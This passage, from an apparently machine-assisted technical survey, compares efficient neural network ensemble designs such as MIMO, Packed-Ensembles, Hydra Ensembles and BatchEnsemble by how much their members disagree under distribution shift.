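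In practice the trunk usually trains together with the heads, and the loss as a whole is no longer convex. The heads still converge, for nearly the same reason. At each step they all receive the same features, whatever the trunk happens to compute at that moment, and the loss is still convex in the weights of the heads. If heads *a* and *b* each take a gradient step of size η on the same batch, the difference between their weights becomes

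$$W_a'-W_b'=(I-\eta\bar H)(W_a-W_b)$$

where $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the loss between the two heads. The penalty keeps that curvature at λ or more in every direction. Unless the step is too large, the difference therefore shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ηλ each time, however the trunk changes in between.

The difference between the heads shrinks quickly in directions where the training features are large, because the data add to the curvature. In a direction that no training example uses, only the penalty shrinks it. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0002, the difference then takes about 35,000 steps to halve. Some of the random starting difference could therefore survive training and make the heads disagree on an unfamiliar input whose features use that direction. The size of the disagreement would depend on the scale of the starting weights and the length of training.

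Experiments support the argument, at least on familiar data. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) trained a small image classifier with three heads on CIFAR-10 and traced straight lines between the heads' weights. All three heads lay in the same loss basin and gave essentially the same labels. In a much larger network, the disagreement rate between heads was 0.000.

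Training each head on different data breaks the symmetry, because each head then has its own loss and its own minimum. The minima lie close together where the data determine the weights well and further apart elsewhere. This is the classical reason for bagging. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) point out in *Why M Heads are Better than One* that random starting weights don't produce enough diversity in convex or shallow models, so the loss of data is worth accepting for those models.

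Training each member on its own resample of the data hurts ensembles of whole deep networks, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also found. In Lee and colleagues' ImageNet test, five networks trained on resamples scored 55.0%, compared with 64.1% for five with different starting weights and 58.9% for a single network. They attribute the loss mainly to the missing examples. Heads on a shared trunk would probably lose less, because with five heads, each trained on its own resample, the trunk would still see over 99% of the examples.

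It also matters where the loss applies. Since an ensemble averages its outputs at use, one might train the heads by averaging first and computing a single loss on the result. But every member then receives the same gradient. If μ is the average of M outputs $x_1,\dots,x_M$, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{M}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu}$$

which does not depend on *i*. A member that was right and a member that was wrong get the same correction. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, four networks with separate losses reached 80.7% on CIFAR-10. Averaging their scores before the loss gave 79.3%, and averaging their probabilities gave 77.1%, the same as one network. They attribute part of that last drop to numerical instability.

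Even heads that differ can use only the trunk's features. If the trunk gives two images the same features, each head will give both images the same output. A trunk that has learned to recognize cows by the grass around them may have kept few other features that a head could use to reach a different prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg make the same point about Bayesian methods restricted to the last layer, which ignore uncertainty about the features. This is a serious limit for underspecification, because the data often leave open which features a network relies on.

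### Branching earlier

A head with its own hidden layers no longer has a convex loss, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions. Lee and colleagues developed this idea into a family of designs called TreeNets. A TreeNet has some shared layers, then branches into a separate copy of the remaining layers for each member. During training, the shared layers receive the sum of the gradients from all branches. Branching before the first layer gives a full ensemble, and branching before the last gives members that share everything except the output layer.

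The reasoning was that early layers of image networks learn simple, generic features that hardly vary between networks, so separate copies are wasteful. The accuracy figures partly support this. With five members based on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, separate networks scored 59.5% on ImageNet. Sharing the first layer gave 59.6%, sharing three gave 58.4%, and sharing all five convolutional layers gave 55.3%, below the 56.8% of a single network. Branching depth made no visible difference in a second architecture, where four-member TreeNets scored between 65.5% and 65.7% at all six depths tested, compared with 64.1% for separate networks.

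Some of the gain in that second result came from more accurate members. Each branch scored 2 to 3 points higher than a separately trained network, perhaps because the shared layers learned from several branches at once. The TreeNets' advantage over their own branches works out at roughly 3.7 to 4.7 points, compared with the full ensemble's 5.2-point advantage over a single network. Averaging can improve on the members' accuracy only where they predict different labels, so disagreement among the branches probably helped less than disagreement among separate networks, even though the branches' average was more accurate.

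### MIMO: one network, several inputs

MIMO (multi-input multi-output), a design by Havasi and colleagues, separates the ensemble members without giving them separate layers. It changes only the first and last layers of an ordinary network.

In training, the network takes M images at once, drawn independently from the training set and stacked together. The images pass through shared hidden layers, and M heads each produce a prediction. Head 1 predicts the class of image 1, head 2 the class of image 2, and so on, and the training loss is the sum of their log losses. At test time, the same image fills all M slots, and the network averages the M predictions from a single forward pass. In a ResNet28-10, a residual network with ten times the usual width, the extra inputs and heads raised the number of parameters from 36.48 million to 36.49 million.

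The separation comes from the independence of the training images. Image 2 carries no information about the label of image 1, so the best prediction for head 1 ignores it:

$$p(y_1\mid x_1,x_2)=p(y_1\mid x_1)$$

A hidden unit that responds to both images gives each head a signal with interference from the other head's image. Training therefore favors units that respond to a single image and heads that use only the units for their own image. Ordinary heads don't create this pressure because they all classify the same image, so a useful feature helps every head equally.

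Havasi and colleagues checked this by changing one image while holding the others fixed and recording how much each of the 8,190 units varied. Almost every unit responded to one image and hardly at all to the others. In their small network, the three subnetworks ended in separate loss basins and often disagreed. With its hidden units divided this way, MIMO behaves more like several narrow networks side by side than like a last-layer ensemble, although Gillis and Trappenberg discuss the two together because MIMO's members share a backbone.

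At test time, the network's input slots all hold the same image, which almost never happens in training. With 50,000 training images, two slots match on average once in 50,000 draws. This makes no difference if the subnetworks are perfectly separate, but if they still interact a little, the interaction could affect their agreement in ways that training did not control.

The network's capacity limits the number of subnetworks. Earlier research had shown that removing 70–80% of a network's connections often doesn't reduce its accuracy, which suggested room for three or four subnetworks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), the individual subnetworks got slowly worse as their number grew, and the ensemble did best with two to four. Stronger penalties on the weights, which leave less spare capacity, hurt MIMO more than they hurt an ordinary network.

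On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 was too small to support even two independent subnetworks. Havasi and colleagues therefore gave up some of the independence that MIMO relies on by putting the same image in both input slots with probability ρ during training. This lets the subnetworks share features, which makes each of them better, but as ρ approaches 1 they become highly correlated and the benefit of the ensemble disappears. The ImageNet model used ρ = 0.6.

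### Five designs compared

Havasi and colleagues also measured disagreement in several designs, including TreeNet and BatchEnsemble, all using a ResNet28-10 on CIFAR-10. Their TreeNet shared the first two of the network's three groups of layers. The table also shows the log loss of the averaged predictions (lower is better) on ordinary images and on images with corruptions such as blur.

| Design | Disagreement rate | KL divergence | Log loss, ordinary | Log loss, corrupted |
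|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | – | 0.159 | 1.05 |
| Heads on one trunk | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.161 | 0.97 |
| TreeNet | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.158 | 0.97 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.143 | 1.02 |
| MIMO | 0.032 | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.93 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.032 | 0.086 | 0.114 | 0.81 |

MIMO matches the deep ensemble on both disagreement rate and KL divergence between members. TreeNet has about a third of the deep ensemble's disagreement rate but only an eighth of its KL divergence, and BatchEnsemble has 44% of the disagreement rate and 23% of the KL divergence. The disagreement rate alone would overstate how much diversity TreeNet and BatchEnsemble preserve, because it counts only differences in label, and their members also differ less in confidence.

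The match is impressive, but some of MIMO's disagreement may simply reflect extra mistakes, because its subnetworks are slightly less accurate than full networks and less accurate networks tend to disagree more. More importantly, the study reports disagreement only for ordinary test images. For corrupted images it reports accuracy, log loss and calibration, so it does not show whether MIMO's disagreement grows on them as a full ensemble's does.

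MIMO achieved 80% of the deep ensemble's improvement in log loss over a single network on ordinary images, but about half on corrupted images. This is a reason to doubt that disagreement grows as much between MIMO's subnetworks as between the deep ensemble's members when images are corrupted. However, weaker subnetworks would produce the same pattern, and the deep ensemble had four members while MIMO had three.

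Disagreement scores by themselves are a weak guide to performance. Plain heads never disagreed on the ordinary test images and gained nothing there, but on corrupted images they achieved a third of the deep ensemble's improvement. They also beat BatchEnsemble, whose members disagreed more. Longer training may explain part of the improvement, since the networks with several heads trained for 250 passes through the data and the single network for 200. On ImageNet, a two-member TreeNet reached 78.1% accuracy, while MIMO and a four-member deep ensemble both reached 77.5%. Ranking the designs by accuracy on ImageNet therefore gives a different order from ranking them by disagreement on CIFAR-10.

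### Packed-Ensembles: narrow networks side by side

In the same benchmark, a simpler method did better than MIMO on CIFAR-10. It was an ensemble of four separately trained networks, each with half the usual number of filters per layer. Halving every layer's width cuts a network's weights to about a quarter, so the four networks together are about as large as one full network. The ensemble's log loss was 0.115 on ordinary images and 0.84 on corrupted ones, close to that of the full-sized ensemble. Each prediction took 0.82 milliseconds, compared with 0.64 for MIMO and 2.54 for the full-sized ensemble.

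In *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022) combine such narrow networks into one. They use grouped convolutions, which divide a layer's channels into groups and connect each group only to the matching group in the next layer. With one group per member, members share no weights and no gradient passes between them. The first layer can be an ordinary convolution, since all members receive the same image.

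A factor α sets the width. Each of the M members is α/M times as wide as the original network, so a layer with $C$ input channels, $C'$ output channels and filters of $s\times s$ pixels has this many weights in total:

$$M\cdot\frac{\alpha C}{M}\cdot\frac{\alpha C'}{M}\cdot s^2=\frac{\alpha^2}{M}\,C\,C'\,s^2$$

With four members, the model is the size of one ordinary network when α = 2 and the size of a full ensemble when α = 4. Another setting, γ, splits each member into subgroups and divides the total size by γ.

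The members of a packed network share nothing, so the arguments about heads on a trunk do not apply to them. Laurent and colleagues trained packed networks on CIFAR-100 and found that the members disagreed more on unfamiliar inputs. Mutual information, their measure of disagreement, rose from 0.195 on ordinary test images to 0.406 on photographs of house numbers with a ResNet-18, and from 0.153 to 0.403 with the deeper ResNet-50. They conclude that the method preserves the diversity of a deep ensemble, but these figures do not show that, because they give no mutual information for a full ensemble alongside them.

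Narrow members also differ from full-sized ones in how much they disagree. A packed network whose ResNet-18 members were exact copies of one another scored 71.7%, so that is the accuracy of one narrow member, compared with 75.1% for a full-sized ResNet-18. Less accurate members can disagree more, and in Kirsch's digit experiment narrower networks disagreed more than wide ones. A packed ensemble could therefore match a full ensemble's disagreement partly because its members are less accurate.

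The experiment also tested which kinds of randomness make the members diverge. Either different starting weights or different batches alone were enough. Even when both were the same, tiny rounding differences from the graphics processor made the ResNet-18 members diverge, to a mutual information of 0.195 on ordinary images and 0.400 on house numbers. The members stayed identical only when the researchers removed the rounding differences too.

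Disagreement between members was not always the best way to detect unfamiliar images. Laurent and colleagues compared how well several scores separated house numbers from CIFAR-100 images, using the probability that a random house number gets a more suspicious score than a random CIFAR-100 image. For a four-member packed ResNet-50, this probability was 77% with mutual information (a measure of disagreement), 81% with the highest averaged probability, and 86% with the network's largest raw output. With 16 members and wider layers, the result for mutual information rose to 85% and the gap nearly closed.

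On ImageNet, by contrast, disagreement within a packed ResNet-50 was better than disagreement within a deep ensemble at detecting images from outside the ImageNet classes. With mutual information as the score, the packed network ranked pictures of textures above ImageNet photographs 88.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the deep ensemble. On a set of difficult images from outside the ImageNet classes, the figures were 68.4% and 52.5%, where 50% is chance. The packed network was less accurate than the ensemble, at 77.9% against 79.2%, and barely more accurate than a single network. It also had 59 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a single network and 102 million for the ensemble.

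The paper's comparison with MIMO is less informative. Laurent and colleagues set MIMO's ρ to 1, so all input slots held the same image throughout training. This removes the independence between inputs that separates the subnetworks, so the poor results of that version are not evidence against MIMO as designed.

Grouped convolutions are also slower in practice than expected from the operation count. With 16-bit arithmetic, a packed ResNet-50 took 51 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 22 for a single network and 85 for a deep ensemble. With 32-bit arithmetic it took 180 seconds, longer than the deep ensemble's 145.

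### Hydra Ensembles: different attention heads for each member

Packed-Ensembles must be trained from scratch, which takes a lot of compute for large pretrained transformers. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* instead creates its ensemble members by pruning an existing model. The method, Hydra Ensembles, is unrelated to Hydra, an earlier method for distilling an ensemble.

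Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, which are unrelated to output heads. They work in parallel and combine information from different parts of the input. The image model in the study has twelve in each of its twelve layers. The procedure makes three copies of the model, removes a different selection of attention heads from each, and usually fine-tunes the copies separately. It then places the remaining attention heads side by side in one network, grouped so that each ensemble member uses only the heads from its own copy. It averages the other large blocks, which process each position separately, across members into one shared copy.

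The study chooses which attention heads to remove in two ways. The *Taylor* variant uses the weights and their gradients to estimate how much each head affects the loss, then removes the heads that affect it least. The *circuit* variant switches off one head at a time, measures a validation score, permanently removes the head whose absence gives the best score, and repeats. The score can measure accuracy, detection of unfamiliar images, or both, so this variant needs a sample of unfamiliar images in advance. The two variants' selections overlapped by only 25%.

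With eight of twelve attention heads kept per layer, the fused network has 116 million parameters, compared with 87 million for one model and 260 million for a deep ensemble of three. It saves less computation, using 46 billion multiplications and additions per image compared with 53 billion for the deep ensemble. It runs nearly as fast as a single model only with 16-bit arithmetic on suitable hardware. With 32-bit arithmetic, it took 82 seconds to process the test set, compared with 94 for the deep ensemble and 31 for one model.

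Unlike most work on efficient ensembles, the study directly compares disagreement among members with that of a full ensemble on unfamiliar data. It does so only for a special version of the method, in which each member had 48 attention heads removed, drawn at random from a list of 100 candidates. The full ensemble consisted of three models pretrained and fine-tuned separately.

| Source of difference between members | Mutual information, ImageNet | Disagreement rate, ImageNet | Mutual information, unfamiliar images | Disagreement rate, unfamiliar images |
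|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Different attention heads removed | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Only the order of the data | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Only rounding differences | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

On familiar images, the pruned members disagreed nearly as much as the full ensemble. On unfamiliar images, their mutual information was about half that of the full ensemble, because it rose by only 0.07 from its level on familiar images, compared with 0.17 for the full ensemble. The paper describes the levels as close to those of a deep ensemble, which is accurate for ImageNet but overstates the similarity on the other images. MIMO could have the same gap, since its match with a deep ensemble was also measured on familiar images.

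The last row differs sharply from the result for Packed-Ensembles, where rounding differences alone produced plenty of disagreement. This is probably because the Packed-Ensembles members trained from random weights, which gave small differences a long time to grow, whereas the pruned members all started from the same trained model. Most of the variety among the pruned members came from removing different attention heads rather than from fine-tuning.

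Averaging the shared blocks might also make the members more similar. The paper argues that it does not, because calibration and detection of unfamiliar images were nearly the same with and without averaging. However, those scores do not measure disagreement between members.

Other results in the same study show that detection can be only weakly connected to disagreement. The circuit variant ranked unfamiliar images above ImageNet photographs 86.3% of the time, against 85.5% for the deep ensemble. But a single network pruned by the circuit method also beat the ensemble, at 85.7%, even though it had no other members to disagree with. Most of the advantage therefore came from using unfamiliar images to help choose attention heads. On a text task, Hydra Ensembles outperformed a weaker kind of "deep ensemble", which the paper describes as three classifiers trained on one shared pretrained model.

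### Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet

*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* also tests most of these designs on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs corrupted at five strengths. All methods used the same type of image transformer. The LoRA ensembles in the table add a separate set of small trainable parts to a frozen model for each member.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, average of five strengths | Accuracy, strongest corruption |
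|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 82.19% | 57.12% | 35.97% |
| Hydra Ensembles (Taylor) | 81.20% | 56.50% | 36.79% |
| MIMO | 80.59% | 55.42% | 34.40% |
| One network pruned by the Taylor method | 80.68% | 55.00% | 34.92% |
| Hydra Ensembles (circuit) | 80.88% | 54.59% | 33.73% |
| Dropout sampling | 80.3% | 54.21% | 33.22% |
| Single network | 80.67% | 53.47% | 31.97% |
| LoRA ensemble | 80.68% | 53.27% | 31.79% |
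| BatchEnsemble | 80.53% | 53.13% | 31.72% |
| Packed-Ensembles | 79.23% | 50.23% | 28.81% |

The Taylor variant of Hydra Ensembles comes within 0.6 points of the deep ensemble on average and is slightly ahead under the strongest corruption. However, one pruned network already achieves half of the variant's gain over the ordinary single network. Pruning may not be the cause, because the pruned networks had up to 120,000 steps of fine-tuning with randomly distorted images, while the ordinary network had at most 20,000 steps with only cropping and flipping. Training on distorted images could well help a network with corrupted ones.

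The benchmark gives no disagreement figures on corrupted images for any method. The mutual information measurements cover only the version with randomly drawn attention heads, on images from outside the ImageNet classes. Packed-Ensembles had the lowest accuracy, probably because each member had too little capacity, but its members may still have disagreed. LoRA ensembles and BatchEnsemble scored about the same as a single network, as expected if their members were nearly identical, but members can also disagree without making the average more accurate.

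For two of the methods, the ensemble's gain over a single network like its members gives a rough indication of how often the members correct one another. On corrupted images, the deep ensemble gained 3.7 points over a single network, while the Taylor variant gained 1.5 points over one pruned network. Under the strongest corruption, the gains were 4.0 and 1.9 points. By this indirect measure, the pruned members corrected one another less than half as often as separately trained ones, even though the two ensembles had almost the same accuracy.

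## Shared weights with small changes for each member

BatchEnsemble members all use the same weights and differ only in how they rescale them, whereas each member in MIMO and Packed-Ensembles has its own part of the network. Extra BatchEnsemble members therefore take almost no memory, but they may have too few parameters of their own to disagree. One group of researchers found almost no disagreement between members on CIFAR-10, while others, working mostly with smaller datasets, found about as much as in a full ensemble.

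### How BatchEnsemble works

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, start from one weight matrix $W$ per layer, which all members share. If the layer has $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, member $i$ adds two trainable vectors, $r_i$ with $m$ numbers and $s_i$ with $n$. Its own weight matrix is

$$W_i=W\circ\left(r_i s_i^{\top}\right)$$

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The weight from input *a* to output *b* is the shared weight times the *a*-th number in $r_i$ and the *b*-th number in $s_i$. With $r=(1,2)$ and $s=(1,-1)$, for example, the multipliers are 1 and −1 in the first row and 2 and −2 in the second. The second row is a multiple of the first, and a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row has rank one. A member can strengthen, weaken, reverse or switch off a whole input or a whole output, but it cannot change a single connection and leave the rest alone.

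The computer never has to build $W_i$. For an input $x$ and an activation function φ, the layer's output is

$$y=\phi\left(\left(W^{\top}(x\circ r_i)\right)\circ s_i\right)$$

so the member rescales the input, applies the shared matrix and rescales the result. To run all members at once, the program copies each input once per member, stacks the copies as rows of a matrix $X$, and stacks the matching vectors as rows of $R$ and $S$:

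$$Y=\phi\left(\left((X\circ R)\,W\right)\circ S\right)$$

A single matrix multiplication then serves every member, although with four members it has four times as many rows.

In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the shared matrix has 1,048,576 weights. Each member's vectors add 2,048 numbers, so four members need 1,056,768 in total, compared with 4,194,304 for four separate layers.

Wen and colleagues initialize each number in $r_i$ and $s_i$ randomly to +1 or −1. Any two members then begin with opposite signs on about half of their connections, so their weights are almost uncorrelated even though the magnitudes are identical. The other common choice is to draw the numbers from a normal distribution centered on 1, which makes the members start out similar.

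### The original results

Wen and colleagues tested four-member ensembles using a widened ResNet-32. On CIFAR-10, a single network scored 95.31%, BatchEnsemble 95.94% and a full ensemble 96.30%. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 78.32%, 80.32% and 81.02%. BatchEnsemble achieved roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the full ensemble's gain over the single network. It also beat four separate, shallower networks that together used slightly more memory.

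Calibration improved less evenly. On CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble cut the calibration error from 3.27% to 2.37%, close to the full ensemble's 2.32%. On CIFAR-100, it cut the error only from 9.28% to 8.89%, while the full ensemble reached 6.82%.

They also measured disagreement, as the share of test images on which a member and a chosen base member gave different labels, divided by the error rate. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more than dropout samples and less than separately trained networks. Wen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limits of rank-one changes. When they trained on half of the data or less, the shortfall disappeared. The accuracy figures follow the same pattern:

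| Share of CIFAR-10 used for training | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.22% | 95.61% | 96.09% |
| 50% | 92.20% | 92.93% | 93.01% |
| 20% | 82.32% | 86.08% | 86.17% |
| 10% | 69.37% | 76.75% | 76.77% |

BatchEnsemble achieved less than half of the full ensemble's gain when trained on all of the data, but nearly the whole gain when trained on a tenth of it. The proposed explanation is that a network trained on little data stays close to its starting weights, so members that start out different remain different. Random signs provide that initial difference almost as well as separate starting weights.

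All of these disagreement measurements used ordinary test images, so they do not cover distribution shift. They also count only differences in predicted labels, a method that overstated BatchEnsemble's diversity in the comparison by Havasi and colleagues.

### Almost no disagreement on CIFAR-10

Zamyatin and colleagues compared the methods under shift, which was missing from the original study. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs (passes through the training data), with four members for each method, and repeated everything with five seeds. The table gives the average mutual information on ordinary images, the most heavily corrupted images, and photographs of house numbers. For dropout sampling, the four members are four passes through one network. The last row is a variant of BatchEnsemble.

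| Method | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| BatchEnsemble, filter by filter | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.043 |

BatchEnsemble's disagreement was about 4–5% of the full ensemble's in every column, while dropout sampling kept around half. BatchEnsemble also resembled a single network in accuracy. It scored 93.8% on ordinary images and 54.7% on corrupted ones, compared with 94.1% and 55.8% for the single network and 95.2% and 57.5% for the deep ensemble.

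Disagreement between BatchEnsemble's members was small, but it still grew several-fold under distribution shift. Given rounding and the margins of error, the factor could be anywhere from about 2 to 7 on corrupted images and from about 2 to 11 on house numbers. These ranges are too wide to tell whether disagreement grew as steeply as it did in the full ensemble.

A faint signal could still be useful if it ranked images correctly, as it did in Kirsch's wide networks. Zamyatin and colleagues did not test this for BatchEnsemble, because their detection scores use only the averaged prediction. By those scores, BatchEnsemble was no better than a single network, as one would expect if the members barely affect the average. Ranking the same images by mutual information would show whether the small differences between members provide information that the average does not.

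The variant in the last row applies a separate rank-one change to every small convolutional filter. Standard BatchEnsemble rescales whole channels, so each member has only one number per input channel and one per output channel. With the variant, disagreement rose four- to fivefold, and the score for detecting house numbers improved from 88.8% to 91.1%, close to the deep ensemble's 92.4%. But accuracy on corrupted images fell to 52.1%, and most of the added uncertainty came from individual members being less confident. The variant also loses most of BatchEnsemble's reduction in parameters. A 3×3 filter has nine weights, and each member adds six numbers, so four members need 33 numbers per filter, compared with 36 for four separate networks.

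Zamyatin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small fully connected network to rule out convolution as the cause. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. BatchEnsemble's members almost always agreed on the label for ordinary digits, corrupted digits and even pictures of clothing, whereas separately trained networks often disagreed. The cosine similarity between members' weights was close to 1 for BatchEnsemble and low for the separately trained networks. A value of 1 means the weights point in the same direction.

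The disagreement rates are stronger evidence than the weight similarities. Two networks with low weight similarity can still make the same predictions, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights but not its predictions. A similarity very close to 1 is more informative, since networks with almost the same weights usually make almost the same predictions.

### Why fewer free parameters do not settle the matter

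Zamyatin and colleagues also argue that BatchEnsemble's design limits its diversity. If two members have weight matrices $A=W\circ(r_1s_1^{\top})$ and $B=W\circ(r_2s_2^{\top})$, dividing one by the other entry by entry cancels the shared matrix:

$$\frac{A_{ab}}{B_{ab}}=\frac{r_{1a}}{r_{2a}}\cdot\frac{s_{1b}}{s_{2b}}$$

The matrix of ratios therefore always has rank one. The ratios between two freely chosen matrices almost never form a rank-one matrix, so BatchEnsemble cannot represent most pairs of networks. In the layer with 1,024 inputs, four BatchEnsemble members have about a million parameters in total, while four separate layers have over four million. The combinations of weights that BatchEnsemble can represent thus form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all combinations. This surface has measure zero, just as a plane has zero volume in three-dimensional space.

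This is correct, but it doesn't show how differently the members can behave. If four networks shared one weight out of millions and were otherwise separate, the combinations they could reach would also have measure zero, yet nobody would expect them to disagree noticeably less than a full ensemble.

Rank-one changes can also have large effects. Suppose the last layer of a two-class network gives the scores 2 and −2. A member whose $s$ is (1, 1) keeps these scores and gives the first class a probability of 98%, while a member whose $s$ is (−1, −1) reverses them and gives that class 2%. The two members give opposite answers on every input, even though they share every weight. *FiLM* (2017), a paper on visual reasoning, notes more generally that scaling and shifting a network's features can negate them or shut them off, with only two numbers per feature.

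Wen and colleagues provide evidence on a realistic scale that rank-one changes can adapt one set of weights to many different tasks. They divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into 100 tasks, trained the shared weights of a ResNet-50 on the first task only, and then froze them. For each later task, they trained only a separate pair of vectors per layer and a final classifier. This consistently gave better accuracy than adjusting only the network's normalization layers, even though they widened the comparison network to give it as many parameters. In an ordinary BatchEnsemble, however, all members have the same task, so the loss does not reward them for differing. The members on MNIST were alike because training made or left them alike, and the measure-zero argument does not explain why.

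### Tabular data and time series

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Zamyatin and colleagues. BatchEnsemble generally matched the deep ensemble on log loss, calibration and accuracy, and sometimes beat it. They used ensembles of ten small networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained for 500 epochs on five tabular datasets. They also built a recurrent version for two time series, monthly electricity production and daily temperatures.

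Those measures concern the averaged prediction, but the study also reports disagreement. To create a shift, the researchers chose the two most influential numerical features in each table and removed from training every row with an extremely high or low value in either. The removed rows make up about half of the shifted test set. The first two datasets below involve predicting a number, so disagreement is the variance of the members' predictions, while for the other three it is mutual information.

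| Dataset | Rows | BatchEnsemble, familiar → shifted | Deep ensemble, familiar → shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes progression | 442 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.000 → 0.001 |
| California housing | 20,640 | 0.001 → 0.073 | 0.001 → 0.386 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.016 → 0.015 | 0.007 → 0.009 |
| Phoneme (nasal or oral vowels) | 5,404 | 0.009 → 0.026 | 0.007 → 0.017 |
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 48,842 | 0.007 → 0.009 | 0.027 → 0.031 |

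BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble in calibration but not in disagreement. On California housing, both methods' disagreement started at 0.001, but the deep ensemble's rose more than five times as much under the shift. On Adult, BatchEnsemble had about a quarter of the deep ensemble's disagreement on familiar data and slightly more than a quarter on shifted data. On breast cancer, BatchEnsemble had more disagreement than the deep ensemble, but its disagreement did not rise under the shift. Phoneme is the only dataset where BatchEnsemble's disagreement rose more than the deep ensemble's, by 0.017 compared with 0.010.

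More disagreement did not always give a better estimate of error either. On shifted California data, both methods had a typical error of about 0.18 (the training values run from 0 to 1), or a squared error of about 0.03. Total predicted variance averaged 0.111 for BatchEnsemble and 0.417 for the deep ensemble, so both overstated the squared error, the deep ensemble by much more. However, a few very unusual rows could dominate such an average, and the deep ensemble still had a slightly better log loss.

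Blørstad and colleagues also checked whether the most confident predictions were the most accurate. BatchEnsemble did about as well as the deep ensemble overall, although on the California dataset the deep ensemble did better among the most certain cases. The test ranked predictions by total uncertainty, which includes each member's own uncertainty, so it doesn't show how well disagreement alone ranks them.

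### Industrial parts

Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, compared BatchEnsemble, MIMO and snapshot ensembles. A snapshot ensemble consists of several versions of a network saved during one training run. They trained the networks to recognize five kinds of machine part, such as hammers and hooks, from 5,100 synthetic images, then gave them synthetic images of ten kinds that were not in the training data, such as gears and pins. All the methods used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with about 81,000 parameters.

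| Method | Members | Accuracy on familiar parts | Log loss | Training time relative to one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 97.72% | 0.105 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 98.53% | 0.044 | 8 |
| BatchEnsemble | 8 | 98.65% | 0.050 | 1.85 |
| MIMO | 3 | 96.63% | 0.106 | 1.5 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 8 | 97.15% | 0.105 | 1 |

Thuy and Benoit measured how often each member's label differed from the label of the averaged prediction. The deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble had the lowest rates on familiar parts and the highest on unfamiliar ones. They combined the two rates by taking the harmonic mean of agreement on familiar data and disagreement on unfamiliar data. A method whose members differ from the average on 2% of familiar images and 20% of unfamiliar ones would score 0.33. BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble on this score with less variation between members.

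Mutual information behaved in the same way, rising substantially on unfamiliar parts for both the deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble. Uncertainty also rose with MIMO and snapshots, but mainly because individual members became less sure. The small network may have limited MIMO, which needs spare capacity for its subnetworks. In a simulated system that rejects uncertain images, BatchEnsemble did better than the deep ensemble at every threshold, though the system used total uncertainty rather than mutual information alone.

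This is the best evidence that BatchEnsemble can preserve both the disagreement between members and the tendency for members to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. It comes from one small dataset with five classes and very clean images.

### TabM and FiLM-Ensemble

Two related designs change which parts of the network the members rescale and the scales' starting values. In *TabM*, Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024) applied BatchEnsemble with 32 members to simple fully connected networks and tested the result on 46 tabular datasets, where it performed better than 32 separately trained networks. They suggest that this is because training all members together makes it possible to stop when their average is at its best, and because sharing weights limits overfitting.

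They then removed the network's first scaling vector, which rescales the input features before the network mixes them, and performance fell. A version with only that vector performed slightly better than the full BatchEnsemble. TabM keeps all the vectors but gives random signs only to the first. The others start at 1, so they have no effect until training changes them. Blørstad and colleagues, by contrast, found that none of their reduced versions consistently matched the full design. Both groups judged the versions by prediction quality, so neither result shows which vectors produce the most disagreement.

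Gorishniy and colleagues have indirect evidence that the members disagree. They tracked the members during training on four datasets. The individual members overfitted and did worse on test data than their average, which generalized well. Averaging can only produce this gap if the members make different predictions. Even the best single member of TabM was no better than an ordinary network. The researchers left uncertainty and detecting unfamiliar inputs to future work, so the evidence covers only ordinary test data.

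Turkoglu, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *FiLM-Ensemble*, place the changes after batch normalization, a step that standardizes the features in each layer. Member $m$ multiplies the features $F$ by its own scale and adds its own shift:

$$\gamma^{m}\circ F+\beta^{m}$$

A FiLM-Ensemble with sixteen members adds 1.3% to the parameters of a ResNet-18. With VGG-11, another convolutional network, pairs of FiLM-Ensemble members disagreed on 6.9% to 9.2% of CIFAR-10 test images, depending on the number of members, compared with 6.8% for a deep ensemble. KL divergence was also higher for FiLM-Ensemble.

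FiLM-Ensemble's extra disagreement did not make it more accurate than a deep ensemble. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and four members, FiLM-Ensemble scored 79.4%, compared with 78.0% for a single network, 77.7% for BatchEnsemble and 81.6% for the deep ensemble. Some of FiLM-Ensemble's disagreement may come from its individual members making more mistakes, as with MIMO.

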